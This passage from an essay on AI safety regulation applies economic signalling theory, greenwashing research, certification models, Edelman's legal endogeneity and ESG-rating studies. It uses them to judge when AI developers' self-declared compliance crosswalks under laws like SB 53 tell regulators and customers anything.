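If F is below B − c (9 in this example), a careless company profits even when it is certain to be caught. A large developer could be in this position under SB 53, because one contract may be worth more than the maximum fine for a violation.

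This calculation assumes the company keeps the benefit of being believed even after someone exposes its claim, as it might if the customer had already signed a long contract. If exposure comes before the sale, the company also loses B, and the chance of detection needed falls from 30% to 22.5%. Even with no fine, a 90% chance of exposure before the sale would remove the profit. A customer who checks before buying may therefore deter claims that a regulator with a small fine can't.

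The value of being believed also depends on how many careless companies publish. Suppose 30% of companies are careful, and being believed is worth 10 when readers are certain and proportionally less when they aren't. With a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 30, a careless company expects costs of 4, so publishing pays only if readers' belief is above 40%. The market is stable when about 64% of careless companies publish, which puts belief at 40%. If more published, belief would fall and some would stop. Doubling the chance of detection to 20% would cut the share of careless companies that publish to about 18% and raise belief to 70%. Checking can therefore make crosswalks more informative even when it doesn't deter every false one.

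### What a reader should conclude from a check

Without effective penalties, a reader has to rely on checks of individual companies. Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 300 are careful. If all of them publish a crosswalk, a reader who picks one at random still has a 30% chance of finding a careful company. The table adds two possible checks:

| Evidence | Careful companies | Careless companies | Chance that the company is careful |
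|---|---|---|---|
| Published a crosswalk | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Passed a check that 95% of careful and 20% of careless companies pass | 285 | 140 | 67% |
| Passed a check that 95% of careful and 90% of careless companies pass | 285 | 630 | 31% |

Both checks pass 95% of careful companies, so an auditor could truthfully advertise that figure for either one. Their value to the reader depends on how many careless companies they reject. A pass on the weaker check is almost worthless, but a failure lowers the chance that a company is careful from 30% to about 18%.

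A second check as accurate as the first would raise the 67% to about 91%, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. Two auditors who read the same policy document and never inspect the systems would tend to pass the same careless companies.

Better checks also make penalties easier to set. Suppose every company that publishes a claim must take the check and pay a penalty if it fails. With the stronger check, any penalty between 11.25 and 180 deters careless companies without driving away careful ones, which wrongly fail the check 5% of the time. With the weaker check, the penalty has to be between 90 and 180. A regulator can't keep raising the penalty to make up for a poor check, because above 180 careful companies would stop making claims too.

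### Detail, reputation and honest mistakes

Detailed claims are easier to refute. A promise of "appropriate" security could survive almost any investigation, but a single log entry could disprove a claim that two people approve every access to model weights. Suppose a careless company in the first example had a 5% chance of being caught if it made the vague promise and a 40% chance if it made the detailed claim. It would gain 7.5 from the vague promise and lose 3 from the detailed claim, while a careful company would gain 9 from either. Detail therefore creates the difference in cost between careless and careful companies that Spence's model requires.

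Detailed claims help readers tell careful companies from careless ones only if readers hold vagueness against a company. Otherwise, a careless company can choose to be vague, and a careful one may do the same for fear of liability for honest mistakes. Stelling and colleagues followed revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind and found that some changes made commitments less specific or weaker without clear justification. They caution that a company may simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, so readers can't tell from the wording alone whether safety has suffered.

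Penalising lies doesn't eliminate them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who faces a larger penalty for a bigger lie, for instance because of random audits. Almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver discounts the message accordingly, so a sender who told the truth would look worse than it was. The senders with the most to boast about all make the highest claims, so the receiver can't tell them apart. If this holds for crosswalks, "fully meets the requirement" will be the least informative entry, and a careful company that honestly writes "partly meets" may look less compliant than it is.

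Kartik also cites experiments in which people told the truth more often than the theory of cheap talk predicts. Some employees who draft crosswalks probably share that reluctance to lie, but it may have less effect when several departments edit the text and nobody feels responsible for the whole.

Damage to reputation can act as a penalty alongside fines. Spence set reputation aside because most people apply for jobs too rarely to become known for reliable signals. AI developers publish frameworks and model reports repeatedly, so they have more to lose. But a broken promise damages a developer's reputation only if someone notices it. Zhu argues that outsiders can audit a safety framework only if they can follow its revisions, which companies often make difficult. Buyers may also struggle to trace a failure to its cause. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes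 this problem for products as familiar as car brakes.

A company may also make a false claim by mistake, for example because its compliance team believes that engineers still follow a procedure they abandoned months ago. Such a company expects no penalty, so a larger fine won't stop it from publishing a false row. A fine might persuade it to check first, but if the law punishes only deliberate lies, the company is safer not knowing. Dranove and Jin review models of a related problem, in which a duty to disclose all findings leads sellers to investigate less. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. An AI developer might likewise skip a test whose result it would have to publish, which is a reason to require the tests as well as the reports.

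### Telling only the good news

A company can mislead readers even if every row in its crosswalk is true. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, repeat a campaign group's complaint that Royal Caribbean presented its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress when only 3 of its 26 cruise ships had it. Those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as selective disclosure, in which a company publicises good news about its environmental or social performance and withholds the bad. A company could do the same in a crosswalk by describing safeguards that protect one model and omitting the models that lack them.

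In theory, readers could defeat this tactic by assuming the worst about anything a company omits. If proving quality costs nothing, the best company discloses to distinguish itself, then the second best does, and so on until only the worst is silent. Economists call this "unraveling". Among the conditions Dranove and Jin list for it are two that crosswalks often fail to meet: sellers must know their own quality, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence. Readers who don't know the law won't notice a missing row, and even those who know it may not be able to tell whether the company hid a bad result or never ran the test.

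Lyon and Maxwell built their model around that second uncertainty. A company has two activities, and each ends in a success worth u or a failure worth d. The manager learns each result only with some probability, and can withhold results but can't lie about them. A manager who knows of one success and one failure may be tempted to report only the success, since investors will think the manager might not know the other result yet.

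An activist then investigates and, with probability α, uncovers the omission and imposes a penalty P, for example through a boycott. The company can gain at most u − d by hiding a failure, so greenwash stops once αP reaches that amount. The condition has the same form as the one for false claims. If the activist succeeds one time in four, the penalty must be at least four times the largest possible gain.

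Stopping greenwash doesn't guarantee openness, because a company can also report nothing. A company that investors already expect to do well gains little by announcing a success and loses a lot by admitting a failure, so under heavy pressure it goes silent. Lyon and Maxwell call this "clamming up". A company with a poor outlook is more likely to disclose both successes and failures. SB 53 doesn't let a large developer go completely silent, but a developer under pressure could make its framework vaguer.

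Better internal information reduces this problem. In the model, if managers learn half of their results, companies facing strong penalties will hide a mixed record when their activities succeed more than two thirds of the time. If managers learn 90% of the results, only companies that succeed more than about 91% of the time will do so, because investors no longer accept ignorance as an explanation. This gives governments a reason to encourage environmental management systems even if the systems don't reduce pollution. An AI management system might similarly make it harder for a developer to plead ignorance of a gap. In the model, though, companies have no incentive of their own to adopt such a system.

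Selective reporting can be substantial when nobody penalises it. A voluntary US programme let electricity companies report cuts in greenhouse gases from individual projects without reporting their total emissions. According to research that Lyon and Maxwell cite, between 1995 and 2003 participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and emissions fell at the companies that didn't take part. A buyer who treated participation as a sign of good performance would have chosen the companies whose emissions were rising.

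### When the company pays for the check

An outside certifier might solve these problems, but it has its own interests. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that a certifier with no competitors can earn the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains.

Suppose that sellers' products are worth anything from 0 to 10 to a buyer, with every value equally likely, and that buyers assume an uncertified product is worth 0. If a certifier gives every applicant the same seal, buyers will pay the average, 5, for a product with the seal, so every seller will pay almost 5 to get one. The certifier earns nearly 5 per seller and tells buyers nothing. If it published exact quality and charged everyone the same fee, only sellers whose products were worth more than the fee would pay. Its most profitable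 fee would be 5, which half the sellers would pay, so it would earn an average of 2.5 per seller. Sellers pay for the uninformative seal because buyers would assume their products were worthless without it.

Real seals often convey more than this, but many don't show how well a product did. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, contrast two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Underwriters Laboratories, which runs pass/fail safety tests, typically keeps the exact results confidential. Similarly, a customer who sees an AI company's certificate but not its audit report can't tell whether the company passed easily or barely.

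Changing how certifiers charge may not help as much as regulators hope. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, US reformers proposed that credit rating agencies charge flat fees in advance, so that they would earn no more for a better rating. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, found that a profit-seeking certifier can respond to flat fees by issuing coarser certificates, which group good and bad sellers together. The certifier earns as much as before, and buyers learn less. But the model leaves out certifiers who knowingly award undeserved grades, which was the reformers' main concern, and flat fees could still reduce the temptation to do that.

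Vague certificates can help when sellers offer bribes. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that nobody would bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But if sellers can improve their quality through effort, the certificate has to reveal something so that the effort is rewarded. This applies to AI safety, since a developer decides how much to spend on testing and security.

Competition between certifiers has mixed effects. Lizzeri found that it can lead to full disclosure, but Dranove and Jin review later work in which sellers shop around and publish only their best result. This can mislead buyers even if every certifier is honest. In the earlier example, 95% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones pass the check. If each company can try three independent auditors and announce any pass, nearly all the careful companies will get one, but so will 49% of the careless ones.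 A company that announces a pass then has a 47% chance of being careful, down from 67% with a single audit. Readers could correct for this if companies had to disclose every audit they commissioned.

Reputation may not keep a certifier strict, because sellers and buyers want different things from the certifier. Dranove and Jin give the example of car emissions inspectors, who get more business if drivers know they pass cars easily. Many local authorities test these inspectors anonymously. Telling buyers about a conflict of interest can backfire, because buyers may discount the advice too little while the adviser feels freer to exaggerate.

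Having buyers pay for certification would remove some of this pressure, but Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that buyers would then learn nothing about products they didn't pay to inspect. When sellers arrange certification, its absence suggests a worse product, because a seller with a good one would have sought it. Similarly, customers have reason to doubt an AI company that publishes a crosswalk but no audit, provided they know a credible audit was available and affordable.

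## How paperwork can take the place of conduct

Economists who study signalling mostly treat a misleading claim as a choice by someone who knows the truth. Sociologists have described a slower process in which nobody has to lie. An organisation adopts a policy because outsiders expect one, but its staff carry on much as before. After some years, outsiders accept the policy as if it were the conduct they wanted.

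### Policy without practice, practice without result

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations base their formal structure more on shared beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like than on the needs of their work. Departments and procedures that fit those beliefs bring legitimacy and resources, and help the organisation survive. But rules written for outsiders can get in the way of daily work, so organisations keep the rules and the work separate, a practice called decoupling.

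Paperwork can most easily take the place of conduct where outsiders can't judge the product. Nobody can inspect a school's graduates the way a buyer inspects a car, so authorities check the teachers' credentials and the list of subjects instead. Paperwork can also protect managers after a failure. An economic forecast that nobody at a company believed still helps managers argue that the company planned carefully, and a crosswalk could help an AI developer make the same argument after an accident.

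Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In the first, an organisation has a policy but doesn't follow it. Westphal and Zajac studied large US corporations that announced in the late 1980s and early 1990s that they planned to buy back shares, at a time when outsiders wanted proof that companies were controlling their managers. Some bought the shares, but for others the plan remained largely symbolic.

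A possible AI example is the safety commitments that 20 leading companies signed around the 2024 Seoul summit. The Midas Project, the watchdog group in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, grades companies on whether they honour them. According to CSIS, only Anthropic did relatively well, with a B-, and the other leading developers received a C or worse. As with the White House commitments, a low grade may reflect only a lack of disclosure. For example, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. A crosswalk compiled from DeepSeek's public documents would miss those tests.

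In the second form of decoupling, the organisation follows its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. Suppose a developer promises to install filters meant to block requests for help with biological weapons, and does so. Its crosswalk row is true, but the filters may still fail. CSIS cites a warning in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers can often get past current safeguards, and that nobody is sure how well many safeguards work in practice.

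Bromley and Powell consider this second form more common and more consequential. When nobody can tell whether an activity works, they argue, the effort to monitor it makes organisations more complex, keeps them constantly reforming and often diverts resources from their main goals. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its voluntary safety policy could be reform of this kind or ordinary learning in a fast-moving field, and the number of versions alone doesn't show which.

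Decoupling can be unintentional. *Faking It or Muddling Through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where a company left its response to local managers, the gap could be intentional or unplanned. An AI developer could easily end up with an unplanned gap if its legal team writes the crosswalk and its engineers never read it.

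### How a policy becomes proof of compliance

Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what happens when such policies reach a court. She drew on the history of US employment law to develop her theory of legal endogeneity, which is that organisations help to create the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

The process starts with an ambiguous law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but neither it nor the related statutes explicitly required employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Employers couldn't be sure what would count as compliance.

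Companies responded to anti-discrimination laws by creating visible measures, such as equal opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Some of these measures reduced discrimination, but some companies gave their new compliance officers no real authority over the managers who hired and fired people.

Lawyers and personnel managers then spread the idea that these structures amounted to compliance. Employment lawyers assured clients that the structures would protect them from liability, and later made the same argument to judges. Even employees and their lawyers sometimes assumed that a company with a full set of policies must be obeying the law, or would at least be too expensive to sue.

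Finally, judges accepted the idea. Most federal judges had led organisations or represented large ones, and were used to seeing formal procedures as a sign of good management. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that as such structures became more common, judges increasingly treated them as evidence of fair treatment, especially in cases that depended on an employer's intent, which nobody can observe directly. Each such ruling gives employers reason to think that having a policy may be enough, and less reason to make it work.

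### What the court records contain

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, measured how much judges' deference to employers' compliance structures mattered to the people who sued. Trained law students read a random sample of 1,024 federal district and appeals court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded how the judges treated 45 kinds of structure, from harassment policies to formal performance reviews. A judge "deferred" to a structure by using it as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated, either without examining whether it was adequate or despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

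In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company pointed to its complaint procedure, which required her to complain first to that supervisor and gave no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged the first of these flaws but still ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

Deference became more common over time. It appeared in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

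The table converts the study's main results into probabilities for an employee who would otherwise have an even chance of winning at least part of the case:

| What the judge did with one of the employer's structures | Employee's chance of winning something |
|---|---|
| Gave it no weight | 50% |
| Accepted it without real examination | 25% |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 23% |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 99% |

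An unexamined policy helped the employer nearly as much as one that a judge had examined and found adequate. The average opinion contained 0.40 structures that the judge deferred to, 0.22 that the judge examined and found adequate, and 0.20 that the judge examined and found inadequate. Judges therefore accepted about half of these structures without real scrutiny, and rejected nearly half of the ones they did examine. The unexamined ones may have been better on average, since employees' lawyers presumably attack the weakest policies first. Still, a reader who accepts every row of a crosswalk, like the judges who deferred, has not checked whether the policies behind it are adequate.

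The study can't establish that deference caused employers to win. A judge who had already decided for the employer could have mentioned the policy afterwards to support the ruling. Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that judges were mainly rationalising. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who were otherwise more sympathetic to employees. It was also just as strong in a group of 450 opinions where the law barred judges from drawing inferences in the employer's favour. This is decent evidence against deliberate rationalising, but it doesn't rule out that employers with good policies had better cases.

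Krieger and colleagues cite experiments that provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. White and male participants judged an invented company fairer to minorities and women when its description mentioned diversity programmes, even if the description also contained facts showing that those groups had fared badly there.

Judges could also examine a policy closely. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, a company said its rule against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The court found that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, had never mentioned it to her before she complained, and would not have broken it by promoting her. Someone checking an AI company's framework could likewise ask whether the company applies a rule consistently, whether the rule was public before the dispute, and whether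 its wording covers the case. OpenAI would have had difficulty meeting the second test in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

### Replies to Edelman

The main challenge to the theory comes from Gilad's *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014), which argues that Edelman's model practically ignores how government agencies shape companies' understanding of the law. Gilad studied how British financial firms responded to Treating Customers Fairly, an initiative by the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator. "Fairly" is as ambiguous as anything in employment law, but the regulator did not simply accept the firms' interpretation. The two sides agreed on some points and fought over others, and the outcome affected how the initiative worked in practice.

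One case study can't show how often regulators behave like this, but it does suggest that Edelman's findings depend partly on the institution she studied. A court sees only the disputes that someone brings and relies on the parties for evidence, but an agency can come back the following year and ask what has changed. The European AI Office is more like the British regulator, while California's Attorney General has to make a case in court.

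Albiston's *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) is a friendlier reply to Edelman's book, written by one of her co-authors on the 2011 study. Albiston accepts that many structures change little in practice, but asks under what conditions symbolic ones might become effective and whether legal reform could limit the process. Even in a compliance office created for show, some employees may take the job seriously.

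Some legal scholars argue that the best way to reduce discrimination is to give employers incentives to design their own codes, training and complaint channels. Krieger and colleagues respond that this works only if courts can tell real compliance from cosmetic compliance, and their data suggest that courts often can't or don't. SB 53 relies on a similar arrangement, since each developer writes the framework that the state then enforces.

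### Is the same thing happening in AI law?

*Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's work to financial regulation, identifies three factors that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries such as lawyers. AI law has all three. The EU AI Act gives developers of the most capable models four broadly worded duties, and SB 53 requires them to describe how they "approach" standards. Because catastrophes are rare anyway, a year without one is weak evidence that a safety measure works. Intermediaries may also be the reason OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks share sentences.

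The courtroom stage still lies ahead for SB 53. Industry practice has already entered the law by an earlier route, however, while legislators were drafting it. CSIS found that state bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions on the way to passage:

| Provision | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Power to shut a dangerous model down completely | Part of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024; absent from later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan |
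| Compulsory outside evaluation | Legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage; New York also dropped it, but Illinois kept it |
| Ban on deploying models that pose too much risk | New York removed it from the RAISE Act |
| Protection for whistleblowers | New York removed it; California kept it |

The requirements that survived were mostly duties to disclose, close to existing industry practice. CSIS suggests that the final, milder text of SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", because New York's act and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it. A bipartisan draft federal law, published in June 2026, has the same core and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, states would be less able to try stricter rules.

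This resembles Edelman's loop but isn't quite the same. *Let's Talk* separates the influence companies have through lobbying before a law passes from the influence they gain afterwards, when they interpret and carry out an ambiguous law. CSIS's evidence is mostly about lobbying. Legislators who compromise with an industry also know they are doing so, whereas the judges Edelman studied often seemed unaware of their own inference.

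The laws also include measures that companies hadn't proposed. Anthropic published a model framework in 2025 to inform legislators, and CSIS was surprised that it had no security measures, such as protection for model weights. Every state bill that CSIS compared includes such measures. The audits in Illinois depart further from what developers had been doing, so industry practice has not strictly limited what the laws require.

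Edelman's theory gives a reason to watch how courts and officials decide whether a framework is adequate. The easiest comparison will be with other companies' frameworks, and SB 53's reference to "industry best practices" makes that comparison natural. If most companies write "as appropriate" where a limit should be, a court could come to see that wording as normal, and a crosswalk that matched it would look complete.

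### The case for building law on existing practice

The same facts support a more favourable reading, largely CSIS's own. Legislators who start from what developers already do can be reasonably sure the rules are feasible, and don't have to invent an approach to a technology few of them understand. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case to Chinese regulators, recommending that China require developers to keep safety frameworks. They argue that these frameworks fit the prevention and monitoring stages of the emergency system China already uses for earthquakes and epidemics.

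Turning a practice into law also changes it, even if the wording stays the same. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted organisations because the model could find software vulnerabilities. This was consistent with the Seoul commitments, which promise to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks. But CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled the decision and that another company might have released the model. A law that copied the promise would have given the public a requirement that an authority could enforce.

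This reading deserves more weight if existing practice has been tested than if it is only widespread. Zhang and colleagues describe governments around the world as "independently reaching similar conclusions", which would be some evidence that the conclusions are right. But CSIS found that many of the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in drafting the American bills and the EU Code, which makes agreement between these documents weaker evidence. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the Code.

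CSIS also acknowledges that the common measures are a minimum that all sides could accept. Existing practice is therefore a good starting point for a law, but the law should require more. China offers one example of going further. Zhang and colleagues report that its 2025 security standard for generative AI sets numerical thresholds for evaluations, which a company can fail even if its paperwork is well written. The standard covers 31 categories of risk, but these mainly concern content and security, and following it is recommended but not compulsory.

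### When a company's own rules change what it does

Employment law provides some evidence on which internal rules work. Krieger and colleagues cite research that compared how different programmes affected the number of women and minorities in management. Agreements setting goals and timetables for hiring or promotion, made with a US Labor Department office, were effective. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes were much more common but did little, and may even have harmed some minority groups.

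The effective agreements named a result, set a date and made the employer answerable to an outside party. By contrast, a company could complete its diversity training without promoting anyone. Most crosswalk rows resemble the training programmes because they record an activity, such as testing, monitoring or review, but not what it achieved. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that research on corporate responsibility should shift from whether companies carry out their programmes to how those programmes affect society and the environment.

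A numerical goal is harder to set for AI safety than for promotions, since nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented. But developers can still measure intermediate results. For example, a developer could commit to having outside testers attack its filters for a fixed number of hours before each release, and to publishing how often they got through. That figure can become paperwork too if the developer trains its model on the testers' known methods, so the testers would have to keep changing them.

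### When a crosswalk helps oversight and when it replaces it

Suppose a regulator can spend 200 hours a year on each developer. Without a crosswalk, its staff need 120 hours to find the relevant passages in the developer's documents, which leaves 80 for checking whether the developer does what it says. A good crosswalk cuts the search to 20 hours. If the regulator still spends 200 hours, it has 180 for checking. But if it concludes from the full table that the developer is low-risk and cuts the total to 60 hours, only 40 remain for checking, half as many as without the crosswalk. The crosswalk is equally accurate in both cases, but the regulator uses the saved time differently.

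A regulator can use the time well only if it can check companies' claims. This requires access to logs, systems and staff, and people who understand what they find. Crilly and colleagues associate deliberate faking with situations in which a company knows much more than the outsiders who judge it. Few outsiders could currently verify a row on model weights, so a self-declared crosswalk is least reliable in the kind of technical area where a busy official would most like to depend on it.

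The regulator also needs something to measure. An inspector can check a result only if the crosswalk row specifies a test, a limit and a date; a reference to "appropriate" safeguards leaves only a paragraph to read. When the law names no outcome, officials tend to check whether the document exists and resembles everyone else's. This is how judges came to accept complaint procedures that nobody dared to use.

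Disclosed gaps help a regulator decide what to check first. An AI company that marked six of 40 rows as unmet and 10 as untested would give the regulator 16 places to begin. If the regulator treated those disclosures as an admission of guilt and left alone a competitor that had marked all 40 rows as met, every company would probably stop disclosing gaps in its next crosswalk.

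## What ESG ratings and sustainability labels show

Investors have long had to judge companies by what those companies disclose about themselves. Many want to know how a company treats its workers or handles pollution, but few can visit its factories. Instead, they often buy an ESG rating, a score of the company's environmental, social and governance performance. *Peer Groups Matter*, a 2026 working paper, counts more than 140 raters worldwide as of 2022.

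Raters combine information about a company's policies and programmes, the results it achieves, and the controversies it is involved in. Much of this comes from the company's own reports. When a company discloses nothing on a topic, raters have to make an assumption. *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) describes two likely rules of thumb: raters assume the worst if the topic is important in the company's industry, and assume the company is average if few companies report on it.

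### Six ratings of the same companies

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent ESG ratings of the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no such relationship. A company in one rater's top 10% could be below average according to another.

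Different agencies' credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, have a correlation of about 0.99. Conflicts of interest don't easily explain why ESG raters agree less, because companies pay for their own credit ratings, while investors pay for the ESG ratings in this study. Charging investors may remove one reason to rate a company too favorably, but the ESG raters still disagree.

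To find out why the ratings differed, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety. This was in effect a crosswalk between six rating systems. They then estimated how much weight each rater gave each category, and their reconstructed formulas explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the original ratings. Finally, they divided the disagreement between each pair of raters into three parts:

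| Source of disagreement | Average share | Example from ESG ratings | Equivalent for two analysts mapping an AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 38% | One rater counts lobbying and the other ignores it | One analyst checks the rules for models used only inside the company and the other doesn't |
| Measurement | 56% | Both rate labour practices, one by staff turnover and the other by court cases | Both rate the security of model weights, one by whether the framework lists safeguards and the other by whether it names the attackers they must stop |
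| Weight | 6% | Both give the same scores, but one cares more about labour practices than lobbying | Both find that the framework has no risk tiers for manipulation, but only one considers this serious |

Suppose the first analyst gives an AI framework 80 out of 100 for testing and 60 for security, an average of 70. The second gives it 40 for testing, 60 for security and 20 for incident response, an average of 40. Without incident response, the second analyst's average would be 50. The difference in scope therefore accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap, and the different testing scores account for the other 20.

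Changing the weights would matter much less. If the first analyst gave testing three times as much weight as security, the framework's score would rise only from 70 to 75. Even when two people weight the obligations differently, most of their disagreement can be about whether the company meets them.

The exact shares depend on the method. When Berg and colleagues used a different statistical technique, scope mattered as much as measurement, and weight still mattered little. The split could also be quite different for AI frameworks. But a crosswalk's author can't resolve disagreements over measurement by choosing better headings. The researchers at Japan's AI Safety Institute, for example, sometimes disagreed widely even though they worked under fixed headings.

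Some disagreements concerned facts that anyone could look up. The correlation between raters was only 0.59 on whether the same person is both chief executive and chair of the board. Two raters tended to reach opposite conclusions about lobbying. Analysts could also disagree about a crosswalk row that looks purely factual, such as whether a company publishes a changelog, if one accepts a short announcement and another expects a list of edits.

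Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect": a rater who gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others. This explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that agencies assign each analyst a set of companies, so an overall impression of a company can influence every score. Another is that some raters never give a good score on a question that a company leaves unanswered, whatever its actual performance. An analyst who admires an AI developer might likewise interpret "as appropriate" generously throughout a crosswalk. Giving each analyst one obligation to check across all developers would reduce this risk.

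### When more disclosure brings more disagreement

Christensen and colleagues studied about 30,700 annual observations of 5,637 companies from 2004 to 2016 and found that raters disagreed more about the companies that disclosed more. Making companies disclose more may therefore not reduce the disagreement.

They explain that raters use rules of thumb when a company discloses nothing. If three raters all assume that such a company is average, they agree without knowing anything about it. If the company then reports that it lost 500 working days to injuries last year, the raters can disagree about what the figure means. One notes that it has fallen from 700, another that competitors average 400, and the third that the company also employs more contractors, whose injuries it may not count.

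Companies that disclose a lot may differ from other companies in ways that also make them harder to rate. Christensen and colleagues therefore examined what happened after countries or stock exchanges made broad ESG disclosure compulsory. Disagreement among raters rose more for the affected companies than for others, which is better evidence that disclosure itself increases disagreement.

In a later summary of the research, Christensen and colleagues reported that raters agreed more about inputs, such as whether a company has a diversity policy, than about outcomes, such as the percentage of women it employs. More disclosure widened the disagreement about outcomes in particular. The researchers worry that raters might respond by focusing on policies, which are easier to agree on but may change nothing.

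Readers of AI crosswalks face the same temptation. Two analysts will probably agree that a framework contains a paragraph on testing, but they are less likely to agree on the more useful question of whether a safeguard that stopped 97% of attacks was good enough. High agreement between reviewers may therefore mean only that they chose an easy question.

Kimbrough and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about disclosure in a study of American companies, described in *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). They found that ESG raters disagreed less about companies that voluntarily published ESG reports. Disagreement was lower when the reports were longer, but higher when they were more positive. The link between reporting and agreement was stronger when an outside party, especially an accounting firm, had attested to the report.

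Kimbrough and colleagues studied whether US companies chose to publish a report, while Christensen and colleagues used a score for the extent of disclosure in 69 countries. Companies that volunteer a report may also be easier to rate for other reasons, so the evidence from compulsory disclosure is probably the better guide to cause and effect. Still, both findings could be true. Kimbrough and colleagues also found more agreement among raters where companies followed an advanced level of a common reporting standard, and Christensen and colleagues argue that disclosure can reduce disagreement only once raters share an idea of what good performance looks like. Longer AI frameworks may not help much until reviewers agree on what counts as meeting each obligation.

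### Signing up to responsible investment

ESG ratings at least come from outsiders, whereas the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) rely on a company's own promise. Institutional investors launched the PRI in 2006 with support from the United Nations. A senior executive signs a declaration, and the company pays a small fee and reports publicly on its progress. The first of the six principles commits signatories to incorporate ESG issues into their investment analysis and decisions. By the end of 2021, the PRI had nearly 4,000 signatories, which together managed more than $120 trillion.

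Signing appears to attract investors' money. Kim and Yoon (2023), in *Analyzing Active Fund Managers’ Commitment to ESG*, found that US mutual funds had a large inflow after their managers signed. In their 2021 draft, the increase was 4.9% per quarter for six quarters. Compounded, that would make a fund about a third larger than it would otherwise have been, leaving aside investment returns.

The funds' holdings changed much less. Kim and Yoon calculated each fund's average ESG score from the companies it owned, using data from three providers, and found no notable improvement with any. They also found no sign that signatories were buying high-scoring companies and selling low-scoring ones. Funds that choose shares using quantitative models were the only ones to improve, and only slightly. Signatories weren't better than other funds before joining either, so signing wasn't a sign that a manager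 had already been investing responsibly.

Kim and Yoon acknowledge that they could miss private efforts, such as a fund manager persuading a company to cut pollution. Their test also depends on ESG ratings, which have all the problems described above. They got the same result with three sets of ratings, which makes it more convincing but can't rule out a weakness that all three share.

The PRI barely enforced its standards. In 2018 it introduced minimum requirements, including a responsible investment policy covering more than half of a signatory's assets. Signatories that fell short had two years to improve. The PRI removed none during the period that Kim and Yoon studied, and announced its first removals in 2020. A careless manager therefore had a good chance of gaining money, with little risk of losing signatory status. Under these conditions, a signal stops distinguishing careful companies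 from careless ones.

A broader study found that the same signature meant more in some places than in others. Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022), in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, examined institutional investors around the world, including pension funds and other investors besides mutual funds:

| | Signatories in the US | Signatories elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ESG scores of holdings, compared with non-signatories | No better | Higher by about 13% of a standard deviation |
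| Change in those scores after signing | No evidence of improvement | Up by about 14% of a standard deviation |
| Investors' money after signing | Inflows up by 9% of a standard deviation | No similar gain |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 13% of a standard deviation would put a typical signatory ahead of about 55% of non-signatories, compared with 50% with no advantage. The difference is real but small, and an investor who chose a manager for the signature alone would often get one who scores below the typical non-signatory.

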